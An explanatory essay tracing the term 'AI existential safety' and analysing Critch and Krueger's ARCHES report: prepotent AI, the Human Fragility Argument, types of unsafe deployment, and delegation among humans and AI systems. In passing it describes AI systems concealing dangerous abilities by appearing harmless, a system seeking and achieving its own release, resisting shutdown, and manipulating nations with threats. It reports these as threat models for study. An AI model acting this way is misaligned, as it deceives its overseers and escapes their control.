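# AI existential safety: the term, its meaning and its use

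## Existential risk, AI safety and AI alignment before 2020

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, defines AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction. The concern is much older than the term. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

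*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, made "AI existential safety" the name of a research agenda. Critch was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger was at the Université de Montréal and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns and funds research on risks from powerful technologies, then adopted the term for its fellowships and its list of researchers.

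Before 2020, people who worried about AI causing extinction used other terms, mainly "existential risk", "AI safety" and "AI alignment". Each of these means something slightly different from what they had in mind.

### Existential risk

The standard definition of existential risk comes from *Existential Risks* (2002) by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom sorted risks in a grid by scope (how many people a harm would reach) and intensity (how badly it would affect each of them). He left a third dimension, probability, out of the grid.

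| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom called a harm "terminal" if it kills its victims or permanently cripples them, so that they can no longer live anything like the life they aspire to. A life sentence in prison, for example, is terminal for the prisoner. He applied the same idea at the global scale to define an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons falls outside the definition, and so does a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years. Both would be horrible, but humanity could eventually recover from them.

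Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, and three of Bostrom's four categories cover other kinds. He took his labels partly from T. S. Eliot. A "bang" is sudden extinction, whether accidental or deliberate. In a "crunch", people survive but never reach posthumanity, Bostrom's word for a society of technologically highly enhanced beings. This could happen if a stable world government stopped progress, or if civilisation collapsed after using up the easily accessible coal and oil. In a "shriek", a posthuman society arises but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation changes gradually and irrevocably until the things people value have almost entirely disappeared.

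AI appears under several of these headings. Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds) among the bangs. In his example, its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. A superintelligence with faulty goals could also cause a shriek by taking over and carrying out those goals. A small group in control of the first superintelligence could cause a shriek without any programming error, by choosing goals that made the world reflect only the group's own peculiar values. For the whimper, he described an evolutionary scenario involving uploads (human minds transferred to computers) and machine intelligences. These can copy themselves almost at once, and the ones that spend resources on anything unproductive, such as hobbies, lose out to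 the ones that don't.

The breadth of Bostrom's definition makes it hard to apply. He conceded that nobody can tell which futures are "shrieks" without first knowing what is desirable, and people disagree about that much more than about extinction. The definition also counts never developing advanced technology, which he called "technological arrest", as a disaster, so refusing forever to build dangerous machines is not automatically the safe course. He favoured getting superintelligence early because it would help with other dangers, above all nanotechnology. He thought it misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%, and he called that a subjective opinion. The figure covers everything on his list, including engineered viruses and nuclear war, so it is not an estimate of the danger from AI.

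Many writers use "existential risk" in a narrower sense. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, found that writers more often meant extinction alone, though this was one reader's impression of the literature and not a count. It cited the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose website spoke of threats to "the existence of our entire species". Two decades after Bostrom's paper, *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) still found it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to", and weighed definitions based on lost potential against definitions based on lost expected value. Any phrase containing "existential" inherits this ambiguity. Critch and Krueger dealt with it by concentrating on human extinction, but other users of "existential safety" have defined its scope differently.

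### AI safety

AI was one of many hazards on Bostrom's list. Researchers who worked on that hazard came to call their subject "AI safety", and the name soon covered much more than extinction.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, is the best-known statement of the wider meaning. It is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of a machine-learning system. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it. It might switch off its cameras if its designers reward it for seeing no mess, or put a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out new ways to mop.

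None of these accidents threatens humanity. But the broken vase and Bostrom's solar-system calculator have the same sort of cause, since in each case somebody gave a machine an objective that left out something people care about. On this view, researchers can study the fault in a small, harmless case and hope the remedy carries over to a large one. Amodei and colleagues knew about the superintelligence scenarios, but thought one could discuss accidents productively without them and that including them tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

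A cleaning robot was a sensible example because machine-learning researchers could already simulate one and reviewers could judge the results. Critch and Krueger observe that most work that could help prevent extinction also applies to smaller problems, so researchers are more likely to explain it in terms of those problems to be concrete. They add that existential risk from AI first reached the public as a science-fiction trope, and that sensational media coverage has put some academics off the subject. Researchers who described their work in terms of office robots avoided that association.

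The name "AI safety" no longer indicated the scale of the harm. Someone who said in 2018 that she worked on AI safety might have been trying to stop self-driving cars from hitting pedestrians, or to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone, or she might have believed that the two were fundamentally the same problem. The name, at least as *Concrete Problems* used it, also left out catastrophes that are not accidents, such as Bostrom's case of a small group that selects a superintelligence's goals for itself.

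### The two senses of alignment

The term "alignment" began much closer to the worry about extinction. Its forerunner was "Friendly AI", a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. According to Burden and colleagues, Yudkowsky called an AI Friendly if it was generally benevolent and its actions were on the whole beneficial to humanity. He proposed that such an AI should serve the values of humanity as a whole, by following its "coherent extrapolated volition". This was roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever the resulting wishes agreed. He left open how much agreement was needed.

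The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), the earliest of the five research agendas that Critch and Krueger compare with their own. Soares and Fallenstein used "aligned" to describe a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Their title refers to aligning a superintelligence with the interests of human beings in general.

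Four years later, in *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, with Krueger among the co-authors, asked how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. The agent no longer had to be superintelligent, and it had to follow a user's intentions rather than humanity's. A program that plays a video game as its user wishes would qualify. This made alignment a far more tractable research problem, since an experimenter can ask a user what she wants and check whether the agent did it, but cannot do this with all of humanity.

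Alignment has therefore come to have two senses. In the narrow sense, it means getting an AI system to do, or to try to do, what a particular person or institution wants. In the broad sense, it means ensuring that AI as a whole is developed and used in line with human values. Burden and colleagues allow for both when they call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of "a particular entity", which may be a person, an institution or all of humanity. The choice of entity matters a great deal. A chatbot that books the flight its user asked for is aligned in the narrow sense, but no one's survival depends on it. A superintelligence that faithfully carries out the wishes of a would-be dictator is also aligned in the narrow sense, and the result would belong to the category of existential risk that Bostrom calls "shrieks".

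Most technical papers need only the narrow sense of "alignment", because a method for making systems follow intentions is useful whoever the user is. Problems arise when a reader treats a result about one user and one system as progress on human survival. It may well be, but that conclusion needs a further argument, which a writer who uses one word for both senses can easily forget to supply.

### A missing term, and earlier uses of "existential safety"

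Researchers concerned about extinction by AI had no established term for that risk alone. "Existential risk" also covers asteroids and pandemics, and "AI safety" also covers minor accidents, such as a robot breaking a vase. "Alignment", in the sense that was becoming common, describes a relation between a system and its user, which someone can work on without considering extinction.

Before 2020, researchers used makeshift terms for the work of preventing existential risk from AI. "AI x-risk", short for "AI existential risk", was common in informal writing, but it refers to the danger rather than the work of preventing it. "AGI safety" specifies a kind of machine, artificial general intelligence, which could match people across most intellectual tasks, but not the scale of harm. Critch and Krueger thought AI systems might conceivably cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level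 intelligence or fully general reasoning.

Critch and Krueger wrote in their preface that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had treated the subject at length for a general audience, and they acknowledged a large volume of other thinking about it, much of it informal, non-technical or not explicitly framed in terms of existential risk. To explain the gap in technical agendas, they pointed to the pull of concrete examples, the stigma of association with science fiction, a computer-science culture in which authors seldom wrote about the harm their work might do, and the number of people, present and future, with a stake in the outcome. They did not blame vocabulary, and the lack of a term can hardly have been the whole cause.

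The term "existential safety" is older than ARCHES. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok": maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He hoped that people would come to give more credit to those who benefit humankind "via global safety". Bostrom (2013) reworked the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* and wrote of benefiting humanity by increasing "existential safety". This is the earliest use that can be documented, but it may not be the first. A December 2011 forum post, *Bostrom, “Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity”*, links to an earlier version of the paper and describes that version as a substantial rewrite of a still earlier draft. Either could already have contained the phrase.

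Bostrom used "existential safety" in passing, without defining it, and he was writing about all existential risks, not only AI. Critch and Krueger cite his 2013 paper in the sentence of their preface that first mentions existential safety, where they remark on how many stakeholders it has. They therefore quite likely knew his usage, though they do not say that they took the words from him. Either way, they did not coin the phrase. Later histories do not show earlier use of it. In 2023, Burden and colleagues described the work of Yudkowsky and Bostrom in the 2000s as "AI existential safety", but they were applying the label in retrospect.

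A few months before ARCHES, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used a similar term, "existential security", in *The Precipice* (March 2020). He meant a condition in which humanity has brought existential risk down to a low level and keeps it there. This is a goal for a whole civilisation and covers every kind of existential risk, whereas Critch and Krueger were addressing AI researchers deciding what to work on.

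## What the ARCHES report meant by existential safety

### Why only extinction counts

In ARCHES, existential safety means the survival of the human species. Critch and Krueger chose this narrow meaning for two reasons, which they call concreteness and agreeability. Extinction is about as definite as a global catastrophe gets, and almost everyone wants to avoid it, so computer scientists can discuss it with more focus. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch said that people in his field are allergic to anything vague, so he picked the most clearly definable thing he could: "are humans there or not?"

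Only one of Bostrom's four original categories of existential catastrophe, the "bang", passes this test. Critch and Krueger set aside futures in which humanity survives but stagnates or goes irreparably wrong. They did not want to debate what makes a future suboptimal, and they thought most readers would not expect "existential" to cover such futures. Critch still considered these futures important, and proposed the term "societal-scale risk" for the wider group so that people working to prevent a permanent totalitarian regime, for instance, would not have to argue over whether it would be worse than extinction.

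Even "extinction" can be ambiguous. If people replaced themselves with digital emulations of their own minds and no biological humans remained, it is unclear whether humanity would be extinct. Critch and Krueger leave the question open because they suspect that the answer makes little difference to current research. A reader's blog post, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), raises the same question but still treats extinction as far more clear-cut than any category of outcomes "as bad as" extinction, which seems right.

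Critch and Krueger also leave out global catastrophes that some people would survive, though they invite readers to apply the same methods to these catastrophes. They avoid the question of what makes AI "beneficial", which is hard to settle because individual preferences are ill-defined, changeable and often in conflict. A system that provably benefited all of humanity would, on most definitions, also preserve humanity's ability to avoid extinction, but people can try to prevent extinction without first settling what benefits humanity. Finally, Critch and Krueger leave out dangerous technologies that AI might help people invent, such as new biological weapons.

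This last exclusion fits poorly with the others. If someone used an AI system to design a virus that killed everybody, AI would have played a large part in human extinction. Neither concreteness nor agreeability is a reason to leave such a case out. Critch and Krueger say only that related principles of oversight could address it. In practice, ARCHES is mostly about extinctions that AI technology causes through its own operation, which is narrower than "preventing AI from contributing to human extinction".

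ARCHES does not try to show that AI is likely to cause extinction. Critch wanted to keep readers who put the chance at 1% as well as those who put it at 30%. Its one quantitative argument concerns natural causes, which have not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that an event will happen in the next trial, after failing to happen in *n* trials, as 1/(*n* + 2). This gives 1/102, or about 1%, for a natural extinction in the next century. Critch and Krueger conclude that if extinction does come that soon, people will almost certainly have caused it.

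### How present-day problems bear on existential safety

Critch and Krueger connect their subject to existing research through three claims. The first, made in 2020, is that the AI systems then in use posed no existential risk because their capabilities and scope of application were too limited. Both limits have loosened a great deal since then, so applying that judgement to the systems of 2026 would require a new assessment.

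The second claim is that solutions to present-day safety problems, such as those of self-driving cars, might help with existential safety later. Critch gave the Future of Life Institute the example of a car that has learned to drive only in dry weather. If it starts to rain, a well-designed car detects the change and pulls over. Anything that is to remain safe forever must also cope with changes in the world. However, a method that works on today's systems but fails on stronger ones could create a false sense of security. Critch and Krueger therefore treat the question of which methods will generalise as a separate research problem.

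Their third claim extends this to AI ethics. Unfair or unaccountable systems often do no physical harm, so researchers don't usually classify them as safety problems. But badly governed human institutions can endanger the public, and badly governed AI could do so globally if it became powerful enough. Critch said in the interview that "safety" usually refers to sudden, local events such as a car crash, while ethics is about how multiple agents can live together without ruining things for one another. The destruction of humanity might take years and involve many parties, so preventing it would draw on both safety and ethics.

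He also saw a mathematical similarity between existential safety and safety in engineering. An engineer tries to keep a car within the set of states in which it is on the road and not overheating, and existential safety likewise means keeping the world within the set of states in which humans exist.

On this account, someone who studies fairness in lending algorithms could contribute to existential safety without thinking about extinction. But Critch and Krueger say only that solutions to present-day problems could be relevant, and they offer no general test for which ones will be.

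### Prepotent AI

The central concept in ARCHES is prepotence. An AI system is prepotent if its deployment would meet two conditions:

1. It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has done so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
2. No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every one of them agreed to try. Merely changing what form the transformation takes does not count as stopping it.

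Critch and Krueger use "AI system" to mean any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or have the same makers. A worldwide network of competing programs can therefore be prepotent even if no single program is.

The first condition roughly matches "transformative AI", a term from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Critch gave the Future of Life Institute the example of a robot that sells very cheap solar panels door to door, which would be transformative but not prepotent. It might end the use of fossil fuels and upset the balance of power between states, but people could stop it by agreeing not to answer the door.

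Another difference is that Bostrom defined superintelligence by ability, whereas Critch and Krueger define prepotence by effect. They accept that a superintelligence could plausibly threaten human survival. But to them, Bostrom's arguments that people could not stop one seem to assume that it would behave roughly like a rational agent, and they wanted to avoid unnecessary assumptions. They also wanted researchers to look for the minimum an AI system would need to endanger humanity, rather than wait for superintelligence.

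They name three capabilities that might each be enough for prepotence:

- **Technological autonomy** is the ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new research and engineering. Such a system might build prepotent AI, or expand its own industry until humans could no more contend with it than other animals can contend with ours.
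- **Replication speed** is the ability to copy itself and use up physical resources faster than people can respond. A virus can kill an animal far more intelligent than itself, because it only has to get past the immune system.
- **Social acumen** is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch imagined a system that wins public office, negotiates deals between countries, and breaks up every attempt to organise against it with well-chosen threats and offers.

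These support the contrast with superintelligence to different degrees. The virus is a good example because it needs no general intelligence, although Critch found runaway replication less plausible than technological autonomy. But a machine that surpassed all the world's leading scientists and engineers combined would already be close to superintelligent. Critch and Krueger's historical example of social acumen is the Holocaust, which they say was precipitated in large part by one man's language. It shows how much damage persuasion can do, but it does not meet the second condition, because other countries eventually stopped him.

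On the web page where Critch and Krueger published ARCHES, Critch nonetheless calls prepotence a weaker property than human-level AI or superintelligence. He also says that prepotent AI is impossible "or very difficult" to turn off, which relaxes the second condition. Prepotence is weaker in the sense that a system could have it without being good at everything, but human-level AI does not logically imply prepotence, because a human-level AI on a single computer that anyone can unplug is not prepotent. CHAI, Critch's employer, announced ARCHES in a short notice, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020), which described prepotence as likely to arrive before superintelligence and the threat from it as "arguably inevitable". ARCHES itself does not argue that the threat is inevitable.

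Prepotence alone does not imply disaster. Critch could imagine an unstoppable system that looked after everyone's health and education forever. To separate such systems from lethal ones, Critch and Krueger define misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI) as prepotent AI whose deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. The three categories fit inside one another:

| Category | Effect of deployment | What people could still do |
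|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | A very large change to the Earth | Perhaps stop or reverse the change |
| Prepotent AI | A change at least as large, which nobody can stop | Perhaps steer the change |
| MPAI | Conditions in which humans cannot survive | Nothing that would prevent extinction |

A system can move down this table after people have started using it, and Critch and Krueger count that as a deployment too.

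ARCHES uses "misaligned" in an unusual sense, based on whether humanity would survive a prepotent system and not on whether the system does what anyone wants. A prepotent system that kept humanity alive in permanent misery would therefore not count as misaligned. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he would have preferred "unsurvivable", but some readers of a draft liked "misaligned" better. He disliked the implied value judgement that extinction marks the line between good and bad alignment. "Unsurvivable" would also have made the definition clearer.

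### The Human Fragility Argument

Why should anyone expect a prepotent system to be lethal? Critch and Krueger answer with what they call the Human Fragility Argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans can live only within a narrow range of conditions, including temperature, air pressure, radiation, oxygen, liquid water and digestible food. Machines can operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars.
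2. Most possible future states of the Earth therefore lie outside the range in which humans can survive.
3. Prepotent AI would change the Earth on a global scale, and people could not stop the change before it went too far.
4. If nobody has made an effort to keep the system safe for humans, nothing in particular directs the change towards the survivable states.
5. So deploying such a system without that effort would probably lead to human extinction.

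The first three steps are fairly secure. Step 1 rests on ordinary biology, and step 3 follows from the definition of prepotence. The argument is also stronger because it does not depend on any particular disaster. Each route to extinction may be improbable, but humans need many conditions to hold at once, and the failure of any one would be enough to cause extinction.

Step 4 is the weak point. Critch and Krueger support it by comparing an arbitrarily generated prepotent system with an arbitrarily generated planet. Humans would probably die on such a planet, and Critch and Krueger expect the same of such a system. But planets form without regard for human needs, while people build AI systems for their own purposes, test them and sell them to customers who have the same physical needs. The system would also start out on an Earth that already supports human life. Knowing that most possible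 states are deadly is of little use without knowing how likely each state is.

A defender can reply that people can build something for a purpose without building it to preserve human life. A power station can change the climate even though no one designs it to. If a much more powerful system pursued a useful goal and nobody could switch it off, side effects that people now notice and correct could build up until they were fatal. This is a good reply. It rests on the observation that ordinary purposes leave out many of the conditions on which life depends, so it doesn't rely on the random planet.

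Critch and Krueger acknowledge the difficulty, noting that the chance of survival depends on the distribution from which the system comes, which in turn depends on how hard people work on safety. They decline to estimate that chance. They mention Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which suggests that catastrophic failures are to be expected in complex systems whose parts are tightly coupled. They also mention research on highly reliable organisations, which suggests that well-run hazardous systems can operate for decades without incident. A prepotent system, however, would have to remain safe indefinitely.

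Critch made a stronger claim in the interview. He thought that nearly every prepotent system people could conceivably make would be unsurvivable, and concluded that they should never make one. He knew people who favoured building a powerful machine to protect humanity from itself, but he considered this too dangerous because a single mistake would kill everyone. He also allowed that he might be the one who was confused, and that aligning such a system might be easy. His argument gives a good reason to keep the ability to correct mistakes, but it does not support an estimate of how likely any particular system is to kill us.

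### Five ways of deploying MPAI

Critch and Krueger classify the ways someone could come to deploy a system that makes human survival impossible, even if nearly everyone wants humanity to survive. They ask a series of questions about the developers, and the first one answered "yes" determines the type.

| Type | Question | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Was no single team mainly responsible for developing the MPAI? | Uncoordinated development |
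| 1b | Did the team fail to recognise that the technology was, or would become, prepotent? | Unrecognised prepotence |
| 1c | Did the team fail to recognise that it was, or would become, misaligned? | Unrecognised misalignment |
| 1d | Did the deployment happen without the team's voluntary permission? | Involuntary deployment |
| 1e | Did the team allow it? | Voluntary deployment |

For type 1a, Critch and Krueger imagine that one group runs a powerful online system for developing machine-learning software. The system lacks a cognitive ability it would need to be prepotent. Another group then publishes an algorithm that provides this ability, and the system finds and uses it. Neither group has built a prepotent system on its own, so neither has tried to make one safe. The Human Fragility Argument applies most directly here, because making no safety effort at all seems far-fetched for a single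 careful company but is quite natural when nobody is in charge. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he expected the most likely risks to be mostly of this type, and that he did not know how to solve them.

Type 1b makes type 1c more likely, since developers who underestimate a system's impact will have based their safety work on false assumptions. Critch and Krueger describe two ways a system's behaviour could conceal its power. People who repeatedly discard systems with visibly dangerous abilities might end up keeping ones whose dangerous abilities are hidden. Or a system capable of planning might learn that appearing harmless helps it achieve its assigned objective. Similar behaviour could hide misalignment and lead to type 1c, in which developers knowingly build a prepotent system for some good purpose but are wrong about what it will do.

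Type 1d includes accidental releases, which ARCHES compares to a nuclear meltdown, as well as theft by hackers or soldiers. It also includes a system that develops the goal of being released and achieves it. In another case, a war could weaken humanity so much that a system people had previously been able to survive became lethal without changing. Type 1e, deliberate deployment, might come from indifference to human survival, from a military or terrorist group's mistaken belief that it could control the weapon, or from bad moral arguments, possibly produced by an AI system. Critch thought deliberate deployment less plausible in the short term than in the long term.

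These types cover every case, but only because the last one includes everything the others leave out. They are useful in practice since they call for different precautions. For example, a better theory of alignment would help with type 1c but do little against theft. The scheme also depends on identifying "the team", which is often hard when companies build on one another's software. Critch later returned to that problem with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023). Their new decision tree focuses on accountability and classifies risks by whose actions lead to them, whether those actors are unified and whether they act deliberately. It covers societal-scale risks, including harms that ARCHES excludes.

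### Social conditions that make deployment more likely

Critch and Krueger add a second tier of risks, made up of social conditions that could lead to one of the five kinds of deployment. They do not claim that this list is complete.

Type 2a is an unsafe race. Two teams that each hope to win wealth or power may spend less on safety in order to keep up, even if both understand the danger. Haste also makes security harder, and a military group about to lose might deliberately deploy its system in desperation.

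Type 2c is human enfeeblement. If machines do most physical and mental work, people may become worse at both, and then mismanage the dangerous technologies they have inherited. Critch and Krueger suggest tracking measures such as attention span, literacy and numeracy to detect any decline. They admit that most research on technology and health is observational, so it is hard to draw policy recommendations from it.

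Type 2b, the economic displacement of humans, is the most fully developed of the four. It begins with ordinary unemployment and proceeds in stages:

1. Well-meaning people set up companies that AI systems run without human staff, perhaps to make finance, manufacturing or supply chains more efficient.
2. These companies outcompete human institutions. Others like them move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the rest with raw materials.
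3. Eventually some group of these companies can sustain and expand an economy on its own. It needs no human workers or customers, so people can no longer influence it by withholding their labour or their money.
4. The machine economy as a whole may now be prepotent, although no single company is.
5. Its consumption of resources and its waste then threaten human life, unless the leading companies coordinate to protect people for reasons other than what people produce.

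In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch imagined board meetings held every five seconds, with an AI system in every seat. The people outside can only hope that the economy does not use up the oxygen, or cool the planet by 30 degrees because supercomputers run faster in the cold. This outcome is of type 1a because no one decided to deploy the economy that caused it.

The step from stage 3 to stage 4 needs more support than Critch and Krueger give it. Under their own definition, the economy is prepotent only if humanity could not stop it even if everyone wanted to. People who have nothing to sell might still have governments and armies, and could use them to close a mine or cut off the electricity. The scenario therefore requires that machines also take over those institutions, or that people depend on the machines so heavily that shutting them down would be fatal. Critch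 considered such dependence a major way for a technology to become prepotent. He compared it to our dependence on electricity, which humanity could probably give up if everyone wanted to, but only with great difficulty.

Type 2d concerns the discussion of existential safety itself. Critch and Krueger warn that society could fail to deal with the risk because people can no longer talk about it properly, and they describe four ways this might happen. If researchers raise too many unreasonable alarms, others will stop listening. If the subject becomes attached to a political party, as climate change has in the United States, opinions about it will follow party loyalty. If researchers decide their findings are too dangerous to share, they will find it harder to work together. The subject's association with science fiction, which had already put off some academics, may lead the public to enjoy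 it without taking it seriously.

Saying less to avoid seeming alarmist also has drawbacks. Critch and Krueger cite researchers who argue that climate scientists may systematically understate their risk estimates for this reason. Critch saw something similar in his own field, where people said "safety" when they were thinking about extinction. He feared that they would never analyse extinction properly as long as they avoided the word.

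He did think the discussion had improved. His rough guess was that at least 30% of researchers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would acknowledge the risk in some way, compared with almost none six years earlier. But this was an impression from conversations with people willing to talk to him, and it included those who thought extinction was inevitable and nothing could be done. Critch and Krueger offered no technical research direction for addressing impaired discussion, but suggested that social scientists might study it.

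## Why ARCHES organised research around delegation instead of alignment

By 2020, researchers were already using "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to serve a person's goals. Critch and Krueger accepted the term and called the alignment problem the first and simplest prerequisite for bringing highly intelligent AI safely into society. But they organised their research agenda around "delegation" instead.

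ARCHES organised research around delegation because "alignment" has a fairly clear meaning only for one system and one person. If several people share a system, they may want incompatible things from it, and it is not obvious what it would mean for the system to be aligned with all of them. If there are several systems, calling them aligned could mean that each one serves its own user, or that their combined effect is one the users want. For example, two rival investors could each own a trading program that follows its owner's instructions exactly, and the programs could still together wreck the market.

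Delegation means that some humans want something done and hand responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. The word applies whether or not the arrangement works, so it extends easily to any number of people and machines. It also describes the humans as the ones who act. The relationship would be one of assistance from the machine's point of view, but Critch and Krueger did not want their arguments to depend on machines having a point of view.

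Delegation raises the same difficulty as alignment. If ten governments that disagree delegate a task to one system, anyone judging whether the delegation succeeded still has to decide what counts as success for all ten. Critch and Krueger fall back on human survival as a minimum standard, so that people who cannot agree on what an aligned system would do can still agree that certain systems are misaligned.

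### Four kinds of delegation and three human capacities

ARCHES sorts delegation by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems, always with the humans first:

- **Single/single:** one person uses one system, such as a self-driving car.
- **Single/multi:** one company runs a fleet of delivery robots.
- **Multi/single:** a committee of governments oversees one system that monitors pollution.
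- **Multi/multi:** many owners send their self-driving cars onto the same roads.

An institution can count as a single stakeholder if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger do not specify how united it must be. They count AI systems as separate if each runs on its own physical or virtual hardware, with a lot of information flowing within each system and relatively little between systems.

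Successful delegation of any kind depends on three human capacities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction have failed. Critch and Krueger compare this to a chief executive, Alice, delegating to her employee, Bob. Alice needs some idea of what Bob can do, has to explain what she wants from him, and needs to be able to cancel his access to the building if he starts behaving erratically.

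Critch and Krueger treat unplugging a machine as control because it overrides everything anyone has typed or said to the machine. One could argue that unplugging is just another instruction, which the laws of physics carry out. They also point out that some machines, such as the internet, have no owner who could unplug them.

### The multiplicity thesis

Most technical work on catastrophic risk from AI had concentrated on single/single delegation. Critch and Krueger thought this understandable, since making a system do what even one person wants is still hard in many domains. But they did not expect powerful single/single systems to stay that way, for four reasons:

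1. Outsiders will want to own or share control of a system that can have a large impact.
2. Its creators may fall out over how to use it, especially if they never settled the matter because they were not confident of success.
3. The creators can make money by selling copies.
4. Other research groups will see what the system can do and try to build their own.

The first two lead to more stakeholders and the last two to more systems. Together they support ARCHES's multiplicity thesis, which is that soon after people learn to delegate effectively to a single powerful AI system, there will probably be incentives for more stakeholders to share control of it, for someone to replicate its capabilities, or both.

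This is a modest claim, since companies have obvious reasons to sell a useful product and to copy a rival's. But these incentives do not always prevail. A developer might keep a system secret, or the system might be powerful enough for its owner to stop anyone else from building another. The thesis is most convincing for systems that are commercially valuable but not yet powerful enough to shut out competitors.

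If the thesis is right, progress on single/single delegation can do harm. Critch and Krueger describe the mechanism roughly as follows:

1. Researchers make a breakthrough in getting one system to serve one person.
2. Developers use it to release several systems, each for a different stakeholder.
3. The systems and their users now interact, so the world has a multi/multi problem.
4. The people who designed the systems did not account for those interactions, because nobody had yet worked out how to.
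5. Errors follow, and they endanger people if the systems are powerful enough taken together.

Critch and Krueger separate the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. A better theory of one AI system helps scientists who study many, but it can still hurt the public if companies use it to release many systems before those scientists have finished their work. Society usually learns from products released too early, but nobody would be left to learn from one that caused human extinction.

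Better single/single methods could also encourage developers to take bigger risks. Two companies in a race may be more willing to deploy their systems if they seem obedient. The companies may also count on being able to switch off a faulty system, which is usually a sound plan but may be politically impossible if the system runs a country's food distribution.

The danger depends on whether people could manage the interactions without special technical preparation, and Critch and Krueger set out three views on this. On the optimistic view, people and institutions with good single/single systems would coordinate by ordinary, non-technical means, as they have before. For example, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned the production of CFCs, in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which has no formal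 hierarchy, agreed on the protocols that run the internet by "rough consensus and running code".

On the pessimistic view, people would struggle to coordinate unless researchers had prepared multi/multi methods in advance. Interactions between competing firms' trading algorithms produced the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, one of the most dramatic events in the history of financial markets. In the First World War, generals had machine guns but not the tactics to go with them. Critch and Krueger add a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of all people can think a thousand times faster than today. This might speed up science and diplomacy, but it might also speed up the most polluting industries or set off many attempts to seize power at once.

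None of these examples settles the matter. The ozone case shows that governments can cooperate, but they had 14 years and a problem that grew slowly. The flash crash shows that algorithms can surprise their owners, though markets survived it. Critch and Krueger therefore take a third, precautionary view, without predicting which of the other two is right. They write that the most useful pessimism "renders its own predictions invalid by preventing them". Their value judgement is that it is wise to think in technical detail about multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the solutions.

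The precautionary view is sensible, but preparation carries risks too. ARCHES itself warns that research on cooperation among machines could help them form an economy with no place for people. Someone who accepts the precautionary view still has to show that a particular piece of multi/multi research is more likely to help than to hurt.

### What the 29 directions cover

With four kinds of delegation and three capacities, the agenda has twelve compartments. Critch and Krueger distribute 29 research directions among them:

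| Kind of delegation | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Single/multi | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Multi/multi | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 7 | 29 |

Twenty of the 29 research directions in ARCHES involve only one human stakeholder, and just four concern the multi/multi situation that the multiplicity thesis predicts. Much of the agenda is work that other researchers already called alignment. The single/single directions, for example, include preference learning (getting a system to learn what a person wants and act on it) and corrigibility (building a system that does not resist correction or shutdown).

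But the count exaggerates this. Critch and Krueger expected knowledge about simpler kinds of delegation to help with more complex ones, so they listed any direction that belongs in several compartments under the earliest one. Direction 12, for example, covers how agents behave when they can inspect each other's inner workings. It appears under single/single control, although it bears directly on groups of humans and machines. They also said that they were not ranking the directions, so four entries need not mean that multi/multi delegation deserves less than a seventh of research effort.

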